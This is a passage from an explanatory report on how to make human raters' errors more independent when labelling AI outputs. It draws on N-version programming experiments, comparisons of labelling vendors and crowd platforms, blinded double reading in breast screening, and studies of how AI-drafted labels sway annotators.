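Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the student programmers had worked without a disciplined process, that 200 tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow different solutions. Their own trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had used a 64-page specification instead of a six-page one and had produced very few identical faults.

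In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than any of the UCLA programs with published failure rates. They also pointed out that their critics had counted identical faults in the code, but failures on the same input are what defeat a majority vote, and quite different faults can cause them. The critics had never tested whether failures were independent. A NASA trial of 20 programs, which used a method close to UCLA's, did test this and also rejected independence.

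Knight and Leveson argue in their reply that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages because it prescribed algorithms, variables and intermediate results. That left the programmers little to decide, and their programs were practically identical in design. If a coordinator added rules to settle each dispute until a shared statement grew from one page to twenty, two rating teams would also have little left to decide, and their guidelines would be practically identical.

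Careful work does reduce shared faults, as the critics argued. Bishop describes later projects that sent every correction of the specification to all teams and checked that they had acted on it. One of these trials ended with no specification-related faults, and a vote of three programs failed, on average, about 13 times less often than a single program. In the NASA trial, where several programs contained nearly identical mistakes, the improvement was only fourfold. Bishop also suspects that the missile problem exaggerates dependence. Its rules join many conditions with "or", so a mistake in one condition affects the result only when all the others are false, which happens on the same inputs for every program.

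Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the field in *Modeling software design diversity* and found clear evidence that separate versions improve reliability, but no agreement on how much.

### Trials with more than one specification

Knight and Leveson's students all worked from one specification, which is equivalent to a single rating guideline. Separately written guidelines are closer to the few projects that used several specifications, and those projects provide little evidence.

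John Kelly and Avizienis produced 18 programs from three specifications, one in English and two in technical notations. Knight and Leveson point out that the same person wrote all three, so only the notation differed. The programs still contained 21 related faults. On average, a single program failed on 27% of 100 test cases and a vote among three programs failed on 20%, though the cases may have been chosen to be difficult.

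In the Project on Diverse Software, which Bishop took part in, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote three versions of the reactor program from two specifications. Testing of the finished programs found only faults caused by omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. The programmers often interpreted these gaps differently, so five of the faults appeared in only one program, but two appeared in two programs. The shared statement in the rating design could cause the same problem. If it omits a situation, both guideline authors must guess how to handle it, and they may guess alike.

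Faults in a shared document are also hard to find by ordinary checking. Bishop reports that in a German reactor project with one specification, 12 of the 104 initial faults were in the specification, as were 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the programmers' own mistakes. Calibration rounds for raters probably work similarly. They can reveal that a rater has misread the guideline, but they can't reveal a mistake in the guideline if the trainer checks raters against it.

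Bishop concludes that it is uncertain whether using several specifications reduces common faults, and he considers the practice hard to justify for routine use. Based on his description and Knight and Leveson's, neither of these trials measured how much separate specifications lowered the correlation between failures.

### Programs written by AI models

Language models can write programs cheaply, which has revived interest in N-version programming. Three studies from 2026 repeated the old tests at a larger scale.

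Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original missile specification to AI systems that write and test code, varying the system, the model and the programming language. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle through all three points, although a smaller one sometimes contains them.

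Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and the other two programs in its group could usually outvote it. About 68% of the groups never failed. The rest averaged about 416 failures each, and none exceeded 419. This suggests that nearly all of them contained at least two programs with the same mistake, which voting could not correct.

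Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 problems. A vote of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and a vote of five achieved 44%. Using different models clearly helped, since the figure fell to 27% when all three programs came from the same model. Mixing prompting styles made hardly any difference, with votes achieving 44%, compared with 41% for a single style. The prompts gave different advice on how to approach the problem, such as reasoning step by step, but left the problem itself unchanged. If people behave similarly, asking one author to reword her own guideline will do little to reduce shared errors.

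Mixing work from people and AI models can help more. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, paired programs that people had written years earlier with AI-written ones, and counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed. On one problem, where programs failed once in 100,000 tests on average, a mixed pair failed 407 times less often than a single program. Two human programs failed 212 times less often, and two AI programs 119 times. If the programs in a pair had failed independently, the factor would have been 100,000. On another problem, some mixed pairs failed less often than independent programs would have, as Littlewood and Miller's model allows, but Almeida and colleagues call the most extreme of these results anomalies.

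### What carries over to raters

The software trials suggest that errors may not be independent even when teams work separately. Two guideline authors who work for the same company and have read the same style guides will share assumptions that neither thinks to write down.

Bishop's point about conditions joined by "or" probably applies to rating as well. A preference for long answers, bullet points or a polite tone does little harm when one answer is plainly better, but it decides the result when the two answers are otherwise nearly equal. Teams whose guidelines have different biases may therefore still err on the same close items, and with only two answers to choose from, they will then pick the same wrong one.

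The size of the effect in programs doesn't carry over to raters. Programs that each fail on 0.07% of tests can fail together ten times more often than chance predicts and still rarely fail together. Two raters who are each wrong on 20% of items would both be wrong on 4% if their errors were independent, and they can't both be wrong on more than 20%, so the ratio can't exceed five. Raters also make occasional slips, whereas a program gives the same output every time, so each guideline needs several raters to show its effect clearly.

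Separate guidelines may help more than separate programmers did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Knight and Leveson had thoroughly cleaned up their specification, and the remaining shared errors came from the programmers' own misunderstandings. In most other trials, the specification was the main source of common faults. Rating guidelines probably contain more mistakes for a second author to expose, because tone and helpfulness are much harder to define than a missile launch. None of the studies above tested this on raters.

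### The invented team, split in two

The invented team from the previous section had one guideline, which made all its raters wrong on the same 10% of items. They also made mistakes on 11.1% of the rest. Now suppose the developer has two teams with separate guidelines. Each guideline misleads its team on 10% of items, including 3% on which both teams are misled.

| Items | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|
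| Both guidelines mislead | 3% | Both teams choose the wrong answer and nobody notices |
| Only the first guideline misleads | 7% | The teams disagree |
| Only the second guideline misleads | 7% | The teams disagree |
| Neither guideline misleads | 83% | Raters make only random slips |

Silent shared errors fall from 10% of items to 3%, and another 14% of items show up as disagreements that somebody can resolve. Two raters from different teams are both wrong on 5.6% of items, instead of the 4% expected by chance, so the correlation between teams' errors is about 0.10. The correlation within each team is still 0.44.

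The benefit depends on how much the two teams' blind spots overlap, which the developer can't know in advance. The next table assumes six raters in two teams of three.

| Items in both blind spots | Blind-spot items that surface as disagreements | Correlation between teams | Six raters are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (overlap by chance) | 18% | 0.00 | 3.2 |
| 3% | 14% | 0.10 | 2.7 |
| 6% | 8% | 0.25 | 2.3 |
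| 10% (same blind spot) | 0% | 0.44 | 1.9 |

The effective number applies if the developer averages the ratings. Most of the gain comes from resolving the disagreements, so it depends on how often the person resolving them is right. With a 3% overlap and three raters per team, both teams are right on 77.4% of items and both are wrong on 3.6%. They disagree on the remaining 19.0%, because random slips add to the 14%. If the resolver is always right, 96.4% of the final labels are correct. The figure falls to 92.6% if she is right four times in five, and to 86.9% if she tosses a coin. That last figure is the same as for one team of three, and worse than the 89.0% that a single team of five achieves with one guideline. To match the team of five, she has to be right on about 61% of the disagreements.

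On the 14% of items where one guideline misleads raters, counting all six votes together would produce a tie 70% of the time and the wrong answer the other 30%.

If a third team had its own 10% blind spot and a 3% overlap with each of the others, the developer could replace the resolver with a vote among the teams. The vote would be wrong on 3% of items if all three teams shared the same 3%, but on 9% if each pair shared a different 3%. If the developer instead investigated every disagreement, it would miss only the mistakes that all three teams made, on at most 3% of items, but it would have to check 21% of items, plus any on which random slips caused a disagreement.

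### What it costs

The number of ratings need not rise, because six raters can be split into two teams. The extra money goes on a second author, a second set of examples and training sessions, and a coordinator. Each team also has to go through calibration, and the developer will discard early batches from both. Answering the teams' questions can be a large job too. Bishop reports that each team in the NASA trial asked an average of 150 questions about the specification, compared with 11 in a later trial with a better specification, so time spent on the shared statement at the start probably saves more time later.

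The time spent resolving disagreements grows with the number of items. If each rating takes five minutes, rating 10,000 items six times each takes 5,000 hours. The invented teams would disagree on about 1,900 of these items. At 15 minutes each, the resolver would need 475 hours, which adds nearly 10% to the labour, and she would probably cost more per hour than a rater. Labels also arrive later, because each item has to wait for both teams' ratings and the resolution of any dispute. Agreement between teams will look worse than agreement within one team, as a later section discusses.

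The money might be better spent on improving one guideline. In the example, with a resolver who is right four times in five, a single team of five would do as well as the two teams if its guideline misled it on about 6% of items instead of 10%. That seems achievable if the guideline's author knows which rules to fix, and disagreements with the other team are one way to find out. Knight and Leveson complained that almost none of the university experiments had compared N-version programming with other uses of the same money, and the same gap exists for guidelines.

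Bishop's arithmetic shows that adding a second or third version does not make up for a poor first one. If each program has a 50% chance of being free of faults, and faulty programs all fail alike, a vote of three is no safer than one program. If that chance is 90%, the vote has about a third of the risk of a single program. A developer with a hastily written guideline should therefore improve it before paying for another.

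A cheaper version of the design has the second team rate only a sample, say a tenth of the items, so that the developer learns where the main guideline misleads raters and corrects it. Mistakes remain in the labels that only one team has seen, unless the developer goes back and relabels items similar to those that exposed the problem. An even cheaper option is to show each rater a different random sample from a large and varied pool of examples, as Parmar and colleagues recommend for question writers. Raters on one team would then pick up different habits from their examples, and a vote could cancel some of them. Any bias in the written rules, or in the pool as a whole, would still affect every rater.

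Correcting the guidelines gradually reduces the benefit of having two. Each time an author fixes a rule that misled her team, the two guidelines become more alike. The coordinator can slow this down by telling her which items her team got wrong without showing her the other guideline. These corrections will tend to miss the 3% of items that mislead both teams, because those items never appear among the disagreements. After a few months the teams may agree on almost everything, either because few mistakes are left or because both now make the same ones. The developer can find out which by giving both teams new items with known answers.

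## Buying labels from several vendors

Raters who follow the same guideline can still have learned different habits from their employers. One vendor may recruit students through online adverts and pay them per item, while another may employ graduates in an office, pay them by the hour and have supervisors review their work. If trainers at the first vendor teach raters to pick a clear winner whenever they can, the second vendor's raters will not have learned that habit from those trainers.

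Different vendors usually get the same guideline and face the same acceptance test, the check that a developer runs on each batch of labels before paying for it. If the developer hides test items in every batch, and the staff who wrote the guideline also chose the "correct" answers, the vendors will coach their raters towards the same answers, including the wrong ones. Vendors have strong reasons to comply. Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, reports that a single client can account for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue. Appen, one of these vendors, said its customers' changing priorities required it to stay "adaptive and aligned with their evolving strategies".

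The invented team from the earlier sections shows how this limits the benefit. Its raters were all wrong on the same 10% of items. Suppose the guideline causes the mistakes on 7% of items and the vendor's training causes those on the other 3%. Adding a second vendor whose training causes mistakes on a different 3% exposes only the training mistakes, because both vendors still choose the wrong answer on the 7%. The error correlation between the vendors is about 0.30. Three raters from each vendor are worth 2.2 independent raters, compared with 1.9 for six raters from one vendor and 2.7 for the two teams with separately written guidelines. Nobody knows what share of the mistakes in real projects comes from the guideline and what share from vendor training.

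### Why developers use several vendors

Large technology companies commonly buy from many vendors. Silva compiled a list of their suppliers from media reports, union statements and company publications, and found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30. Amazon appears to work with 18, and Google and Microsoft with 15 each. The list is probably incomplete. It covers every kind of human data work, including labelling for self-driving cars, and doesn't show how many vendors rate chatbot answers or whether any two of them rate the same items.

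*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed what five developers had published about six families of models. Most of the developers explained what kind of feedback they collected but gave few details about how they selected and trained the people who provided it.

According to Silva, holding several contracts lets companies avoid dependence on one supplier and shop around for the best deal. Confidentiality became another reason to change vendors in June 2025, when Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI. Reuters reported in *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) that Google, which had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024 and planned to spend about $200 million in 2025, now intended to leave. Customers often give Scale's workers proprietary data and prototype products, and Meta's competitors feared that Meta would learn their plans.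 OpenAI had begun to pull back months earlier. Its finance chief said after the deal that Scale would remain one of its many vendors, but within a week Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* that the work was ending.

None of these accounts mentions hiring several vendors to make raters' mistakes more independent. A company that hires a dozen vendors for other reasons may still get some independence, but if each vendor does a separate job, the company can't tell whether it has. Vendors may also share a platform. Microsoft's UHRS connects directly to at least three of them, so their raters may work in the same interface and pick up the same habits from it.

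### Comparisons of crowd platforms

The most detailed comparisons of suppliers come from psychology, where researchers recruit survey participants online. Many use Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, or Prolific, which has its own pool of participants. CloudResearch recruits from MTurk and adds its own screening. Qualtrics and Dynata recruit participants for the researcher.

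In *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2021) requested 500 Americans from each of five platforms and panels. They tested whether participants followed instructions hidden in the questions, could summarise a task in their own words, and would falsely claim to have solved an impossible puzzle to earn a small bonus. On Prolific, 81% understood both tasks they had to summarise, compared with 42% to 52% on the other four. About 84% of Prolific's participants were honest about the puzzle, compared with 55% on MTurk.

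Prolific paid for the study, and four of the five authors were its employees or served on its advisory board, but the first author, who collected the data, had no ties to the company. Litman, Moss and colleagues (2021), who worked for CloudResearch, objected in *Reply to MTurk, Prolific or panels?* that the researchers had switched off CloudResearch's quality filters, some of which are on by default. When Litman's team repeated the study with the filters on, CloudResearch's data were better than Prolific's. They also complained, in the blog post *Comparing Data Quality on CloudResearch to Prolific*, that the researchers had paid participants £1.50 on Prolific but only $1.50 on MTurk and CloudResearch.

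Peer and colleagues then ran a second study of 1,461 people, using filters on every platform. On an overall quality score from 0 to 7, Prolific averaged 5.87, CloudResearch 5.78 and MTurk 4.55. The difference between Prolific and CloudResearch was small enough to be chance.

Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) recruited 2,729 people from four platforms and a pool of psychology students for *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, and took no money from any platform. They counted as high-quality the respondents who passed at least four of five attention checks, spent at least three minutes on the survey and met several other conditions, such as having a unique internet address.

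| Source of participants | High-quality respondents | Cost of each one |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 67.9% | $1.90 |
| CloudResearch | 62.0% | $2.00 |
| Qualtrics | 53.2% | $8.17 |
| Students | 52.8% | No payment |
| MTurk | 26.4% | $4.36 |

*Caution when Crowdsourcing*, an independent comparison by OConnell, Bautista and colleagues, also found that Prolific did better than MTurk. It did not screen participants for past performance. Only 35 of 354 MTurk participants gave usable data, compared with 153 of 345 on Prolific.

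These studies help a developer avoid a bad supplier, but they don't show whether two suppliers make the same mistakes. An attention check catches people who don't read the question, but a rater who carefully follows a misleading guideline will pass it. Two equally accurate vendors can also share all, some or none of their errors. If raters from each are wrong on 20% of items, the correlation between their errors could be anywhere from −0.25 to 1.

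*Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) compared ratings of the same video clips from MTurk and Prolific. The study ran each test five times on each platform, with new participants every time. The platforms' average scores for individual clips had a correlation of 0.94, but Prolific's participants gave significantly lower scores to clips that froze. Two vendors can therefore agree closely overall and still disagree about one type of flaw. Since the clips had no correct scores, the high correlation could reflect good judgment on both platforms or a shared bias.

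### When two vendors employ the same people

Hiring a second vendor achieves less if its raters also work for the first. In the first study by Peer and colleagues, 43% of MTurk participants said they had used Prolific several or many times, and 34% used no other platform. On Prolific, 21% of participants had also used MTurk. The overlap was similar in the second study, at 32% and 23%, even though the researchers had screened participants for past performance.

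Vendors with different brand names can also draw on the same workers. CloudResearch's participants in these studies came from MTurk, and Peer and colleagues had to delete 79 repeat submissions from their first study, 78 of them from the CloudResearch and MTurk samples. Litman and colleagues, who compete with Qualtrics, write that Qualtrics has no panel of its own and gets participants from other suppliers. Douglas and colleagues confirm that it distributes surveys on other platforms without telling the researcher which ones. Panel companies also buy access to their competitors' participants, according to *Online panels in social science research*.

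Comparable figures for AI labelling vendors don't seem to be public, but some overlap is likely. Several vendors in Silva's list are platforms for independent contractors. Scale AI told SOMO that contractors on its Remotasks platform choose when and how much they work, which leaves them free to work for others. Overlap is probably greatest for rare skills, since two vendors looking for Korean-speaking pharmacists will find many of the same people.

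Moderate overlap between the vendors' raters would reduce the benefit of a second vendor but not eliminate it. In the invented example, suppose 43% of the second vendor's raters also work for the first and have picked up its habits. Six raters are then worth about 2.1 independent ones instead of 2.2, so the developer loses almost a third of an already small gain.

A developer can't easily find these people, because each vendor gives them a different ID. Douglas and colleagues could block repeat participants only between MTurk and CloudResearch, which use the same IDs. Both vendors can turn their raters' email addresses into codes with the same one-way formula. The developer can then count matching codes without learning anyone's name, although it will miss raters who gave each vendor a different address. Before signing, it should also ask each vendor whether it subcontracts work or buys raters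 from other suppliers. Even separate workforces may share errors if raters at both firms secretly consult the same chatbot.

### Giving every vendor the same items

HelpSteer3's two vendors rated different items, so nobody can be sure why Translated's raters hedged more than Scale AI's. Wang and colleagues suggest that Translated's multilingual prompts may have been easier because they came from ShareGPT, an older collection of conversations that users volunteered.

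The programming prompts also came from ShareGPT, yet Scale AI's raters gave strong verdicts on them, as they did on the general and science items. This is evidence for the vendor, rather than the source of the prompts, as the explanation. The source could still matter, because older models may have handled foreign languages worse than code, leading users to send simpler multilingual requests.

The developer can avoid this problem by following a few rules:

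- Every vendor labels a common set of items, drawn at random from all topics. As with any pilot, about 1,000 items with known answers are enough to show large differences.
- The developer mixes these items into ordinary batches without marking them, so that a vendor can't give them to its best people.
- Outside the common set, the developer divides each topic among the vendors at random.
- New common items go out regularly, because vendors replace raters and change their training.

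Sometimes only one vendor has raters for a topic. If only Translated could supply Korean speakers, the developer could still have asked some of them to rate the same English items as Scale AI's raters. That would have shown whether Translated's raters were generally more cautious, but not whether they judged Korean answers well.

Repeating a task with different groups of raters is an established way to check whether its results are reliable. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) examines the reliability of nine published labelling studies. It includes a task that four groups repeated separately, one each from Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest and one international.

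### Testing for vendor effects

Suppose each vendor assigns 20 raters to the common items, and the items reach raters at random. The first vendor's raters choose the longer answer 62% of the time, and the second vendor's raters choose it 54% of the time. To check whether the eight-point gap could be due to chance, the developer randomly splits the 40 raters into two groups of 20, regardless of vendor, and calculates the gap between the groups. It repeats this several thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produce a gap of eight points or more, the vendors probably differ.

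The developer has to keep each rater's labels together when it makes these splits. If it shuffled individual labels, the quirks of one rater who had labelled hundreds of items could look like a habit of the whole vendor. The video study is a good reason to repeat the test for each topic and each common type of flaw, but a developer who runs twenty such tests should expect about one false alarm.

A gap between vendors doesn't show which one is right. To find out, the developer needs items with known answers, which also let it calculate the error correlations within and between vendors. If the two correlations are about equal, adding the second vendor has not made the errors more independent, and the shared mistakes probably come from the guideline, the items or overlapping staff. A sensible next step would be to give one vendor a separately written guideline.

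The usual methods of combining ratings can discard the information a second vendor adds. If three raters from one vendor give +2 and two from another give −1, HelpSteer3's filter removes both of the second vendor's ratings. It is better to get an overall rating from each vendor and investigate the items on which the vendors differ, as with separate teams.

### What it costs

With two vendors, the developer negotiates two contracts, answers questions from two sets of trainers and discards the early batches from two calibration periods. Lambert puts even a small contract at about $500,000, so a project of that size may be too small to divide. Splitting the work may also forfeit a volume discount. Since vendors and developers negotiate prices privately, the simplest way to learn the difference is to ask for quotes on both the full volume and half of it.

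Uneven quality also costs money. Suppose one vendor's verdicts are right on 90% of items, the other's on 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 30% of items, compared with 18% if both were right on 90%. The better vendor will be right in three quarters of that 30%, so whoever resolves the disagreements will mostly be correcting the weaker vendor.

Each extra vendor is another company that sees the developer's prompts, unreleased models and guidelines, and whose owners may change. The developer can limit the exposure by sending the second vendor only the items that both vendors rate, but it then learns about shared errors in that sample without correcting the rest. Mercor, a competitor of Scale AI, told Reuters that many laboratories now want to employ raters directly to keep their data secure, but each laboratory's raters would then have the same employer again.

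A developer that switches vendors may be unable to compare old labels with new ones. If the first vendor labelled everything until June and its replacement labelled everything afterwards, a change in the ratings could come from the new raters or from newer models producing different answers. Having both vendors label the same items for a few weeks would separate the two explanations. If the first vendor has already gone, the replacement can relabel a random sample of the old items.

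## Rating without seeing model drafts or other ratings

Many projects save time by showing raters a model's draft verdict, which they only confirm or correct. Raters from two vendors with two guidelines will still make the same mistakes if they all see the same draft. Blind rating hides both the drafts and other raters' decisions.

### How a draft makes raters err together

Suppose a user asks when a museum opens. One answer says nine o'clock and the other says ten, and a model drafts a rating in favor of nine because it learned the old opening hours. A rater who doesn't see the draft has to look the hours up. A rater who sees it only has to decide whether it looks wrong, and nine o'clock is a normal opening time, so five raters may all approve the draft. They would probably catch an implausible time, such as three in the morning, so the mistakes that get through are mostly plausible ones.

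Showing raters a model draft can make each of them more accurate and still make their majority vote less accurate. Suppose five raters are each wrong on 20% of items, and their errors are independent. The draft is wrong on 12% of items, independently of the raters' own errors. If each rater accepts the draft unchecked on her own random half of the items and judges the rest as before, her error rate falls to 16%. But when the draft is wrong, each rater is wrong 60% of the time. The majority vote is then wrong on 8.9% of all items, compared with 5.8% when nobody sees the draft.

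In this example, the draft helps a single rater if it is more than 80% accurate, because that is her own accuracy. To help the vote of five raters, it has to be about 93% accurate. An experiment that scores raters one at a time can therefore show that drafts help even if they would make the team's vote less accurate.

### Labelling conversations with and without suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much suggestions change a group's labels. They used 200 excerpts from small-group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Community workers had already written a list of 20 themes, such as not wanting to get the virus. Five crowdworkers read each excerpt and chose the themes that applied. The final label included every theme that at least three of them chose.

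One group worked without help. The others saw themes that the language model GPT-4 had suggested, either in a list headed "Suggested tags", in the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", or already highlighted on the form. Schroeder and her colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, and with conversations from Boston. The 410 participants made over 7,000 annotations, and each person worked under only one condition.

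The New York raters accepted most of what GPT-4 suggested:

| Share of GPT-4's themes chosen by | Raters without suggestions | Raters with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five raters | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three formats. If a majority of raters would have accepted 40% of the themes anyway, the suggestions led a majority to accept roughly 70% to 80% of the rest. Telling raters that the suggestions came from AI did not stop this. The highlighted format increased unanimity the most, with all five raters choosing the same 38% of the suggested themes.

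The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better at the task. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of a model's labels that are in the answer key with the share of the key's labels that the model found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 when the key was the unaided raters' majority labels and 0.79 when the key came from raters who had seen its suggestions. Llama rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. A developer who builds a test from assisted labels is partly grading the model against its own answers.

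The two models also agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with the unaided raters. Giving half of a team drafts from GPT-4 and the other half drafts from Llama would probably have shifted both halves' ratings in similar directions.

The suggestions also changed individual findings. Raters without suggestions attached the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts, and raters with suggestions attached it to 19. A health department that counted the labels would have drawn different conclusions about why people got vaccinated. Quality checks didn't reveal the problem. Raters failed 11.6% of the questions testing their understanding of the task, with no significant difference between the conditions, and raters with suggestions felt more confident.

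The suggestions did not save time either. Unaided raters spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt, compared with 66 seconds for those with highlighted themes and about 78 for those with a list. But raters with suggestions also had to answer a short question about how helpful the suggestions were. If that took 12 seconds, the highlighted themes did not slow raters down, but the lists still did.

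The task was subjective, and unaided raters had only low to medium agreement. There was no independent answer key, so the experiment shows that GPT-4 changed the labels but not that it made them worse. Choosing the better of two condolence letters is similarly subjective, and a rater without a firm opinion has little reason to reject a plausible draft. Specialists, or raters who can look up the answer, may be influenced less.

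### When one radiologist can see another's decision

The best evidence on hiding one person's decision from the next comes from breast cancer screening, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms. In England, if the readers disagree about whether to recall a woman for further tests, a third reader or a small group decides. This step, called arbitration, does the same job as the resolver in a rating project with two teams.

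Cases can skip arbitration when the second reader sees the first reader's decision. Suppose the first reader recalls a woman because of a harmless shadow. A second reader who judges alone may see nothing worrying, and the disagreement sends the case to arbitration, where the recall can be overturned. If the second reader sees the first decision, they may go along with it, so the case skips arbitration and the woman comes back for tests she doesn't need.

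*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) looked for this effect in the records of 1,119,191 women from 43 English screening centres. For about a third of the women, the software hid the first reader's opinion from the second reader, showing only the word "Entered".

| Outcome | Second reader blind | Second reader not blind |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader disagrees when the first wants a recall | 38.6% | 33.0% |
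| Women recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Recalled women who had cancer (predictive value) | 22.1% | 20.6% |

For every 1,000 women whom the first reader wanted to recall, the second reader disagreed in about 56 fewer cases when able to see that decision. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, blinding hardly changed the second reader's decisions.

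Cooper and colleagues found lower odds of recall with blinding after adjusting for age, earlier screening and differences between readers and centres. The odds ratio was 0.923 for women having their first screening at age 60, and 0.869 for women of average age who had attended before. They found no clear change in the number of cancers detected (odds ratio 1.029, plausible range 0.970 to 1.089).

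The study was observational, and part of the difference probably comes from the centres. First readers decide before second readers, so the second decision can't influence them, but they also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind (5.09% compared with 5.35%). The result was similar in the six centres that used both methods (odds ratio 0.883), so differences between centres are less likely to explain the whole effect.

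Blinding had a different result in a Dutch programme that recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. Cooper and colleagues report that blind reading there caught 83.1% of cancers, compared with 75.5% for non-blind reading, but also recalled more healthy women. Blinding produces disagreements, and their value depends on how the pipeline handles them. A pipeline that discards contested items, as HelpSteer3's filter did, would gain little from blinding.

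A later Dutch study suggests how much blinding can reduce shared errors. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) followed 99,013 mammograms that two radiologists had each read blind. The first radiologist caught 616 cancers, the second caught another 82, and both missed 168. Assuming the radiologists were equally good, the correlation between their errors is about 0.54. The same calculation gave 0.79 for the earlier Dutch mammograms that Duijm and colleagues studied, where the second radiologist could see the first one's opinion. By these estimates, two radiologists are worth 1.3 independent ones with blinding and 1.1 without it.

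We can't attribute the whole difference to blinding, because the programme had switched from film to digital images by the later study. The radiologists were also still exposed to a shared influence, because they could see whether the radiographer would have recalled the woman.

Letting raters choose whether to see earlier ratings doesn't keep their judgments independent. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined a Scottish service in which the second reader starts without seeing the first reader's opinion but may open it. Across 81 pairs of readers, agreement was higher when the first reader had more experience than the second, and lower when the second had more. The records don't show who looked, but junior readers seem to have deferred to senior ones. De Vries and colleagues found no significant effect on the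 number of cancers detected, although differences between pairs that had read few cases were too noisy to rule one out.

### Drafts that improved the ratings

The case against showing raters drafts is weaker when the raters are skilled and the draft gives them something to check. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google with professional translators, who grade a translation by marking each error and its severity. The translators revised a finished set of marks without being told whether it came from themselves, a colleague or a language model.

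Translations have no answer key, so Riley and colleagues measured rating quality by how often two separate groups of translators agreed on which of two translations was better, or that they were equal. When both groups worked from scratch, agreement was 0.53 for Chinese to English and 0.57 for English to German. When both groups revised existing human marks, it rose to 0.57 and 0.66. Nobody belonged to both groups, so the translators in one could not have copied the other.

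Translators who started from a model's marks also nearly always agreed more closely with the revised human marks than translators who started from nothing. Simple copying cannot explain the gain, because the comparison marks contained no model drafts. However, a mistake shared by both groups would not show up in any agreement score.

The translators did far more than approve the drafts. Human marking from scratch had found 2.7 times as many errors as the models had, and translators who received a model's marks marked about two new errors for every one already there. To test whether translators trusted the existing marks too much, Riley and colleagues planted false ones on correct parts of the text. On average, translators left 12.8% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese to English and 24.8% in English to German. A minority of translators accounted for most of these, including one who kept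 78.8%. A developer who uses drafts can plant false marks in the same way to find raters who approve everything.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked crowdworkers whether sentences written by Gemini models were factually accurate, using labels from high-quality raters as the correct answers. A fact-checking model searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. On 280 sentences where this model was least confident, raters without help were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for raters who saw only the search results and quoted evidence.

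Showing raters only the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model was right, and did no detectable harm where it was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Raters did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled. With only the quoted evidence, each rater could draw her own conclusion, but every rater would still have seen the same misleading web page if one was quoted.

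In a later round, the same pool of raters had become much better at the task, and the evidence no longer helped. The full draft, including the verdict and the model's confidence, now made them significantly less accurate. A developer who tests a draft during the first week of a contract may therefore keep using it long after it stops helping.

Drafts both help and mislead experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. Their accuracy improved overall, but in about 7% of cases a wrong AI estimate led an expert to abandon a correct judgment. The AI estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own earlier one, and more when the expert had to hurry. Because every expert saw the same AI estimates,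 a panel would have difficulty correcting these mistakes.

The form can also make a draft harder to reject. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) had people check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants corrected fewer errors when the form required them to supply the right figure for each error they flagged. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more mistakes than people who liked it. A project that uses drafts should therefore make accepting a draft take as much work as changing it, for instance by asking for a written reason either way.

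### Ways to use a draft without showing it to everyone

A fully blind interface shows the prompt, the two answers and the guideline. It hides drafts, other people's ratings, running totals and the names of earlier raters. It should present the answers in random order, so that the one the model prefers isn't always on the left. The developer loses any benefit the drafts would have provided.

In blind-first rating, each rater submits a judgment, which the software locks before showing the model's draft. The rater can then submit a second judgment with a reason, and the developer keeps both. *First Impressions* (2026) reports an experiment on consumer products in which AI summaries swayed people's ratings more when they appeared before customer reviews than after them. Raters who have already looked at both answers may likewise be swayed less by a model's draft.

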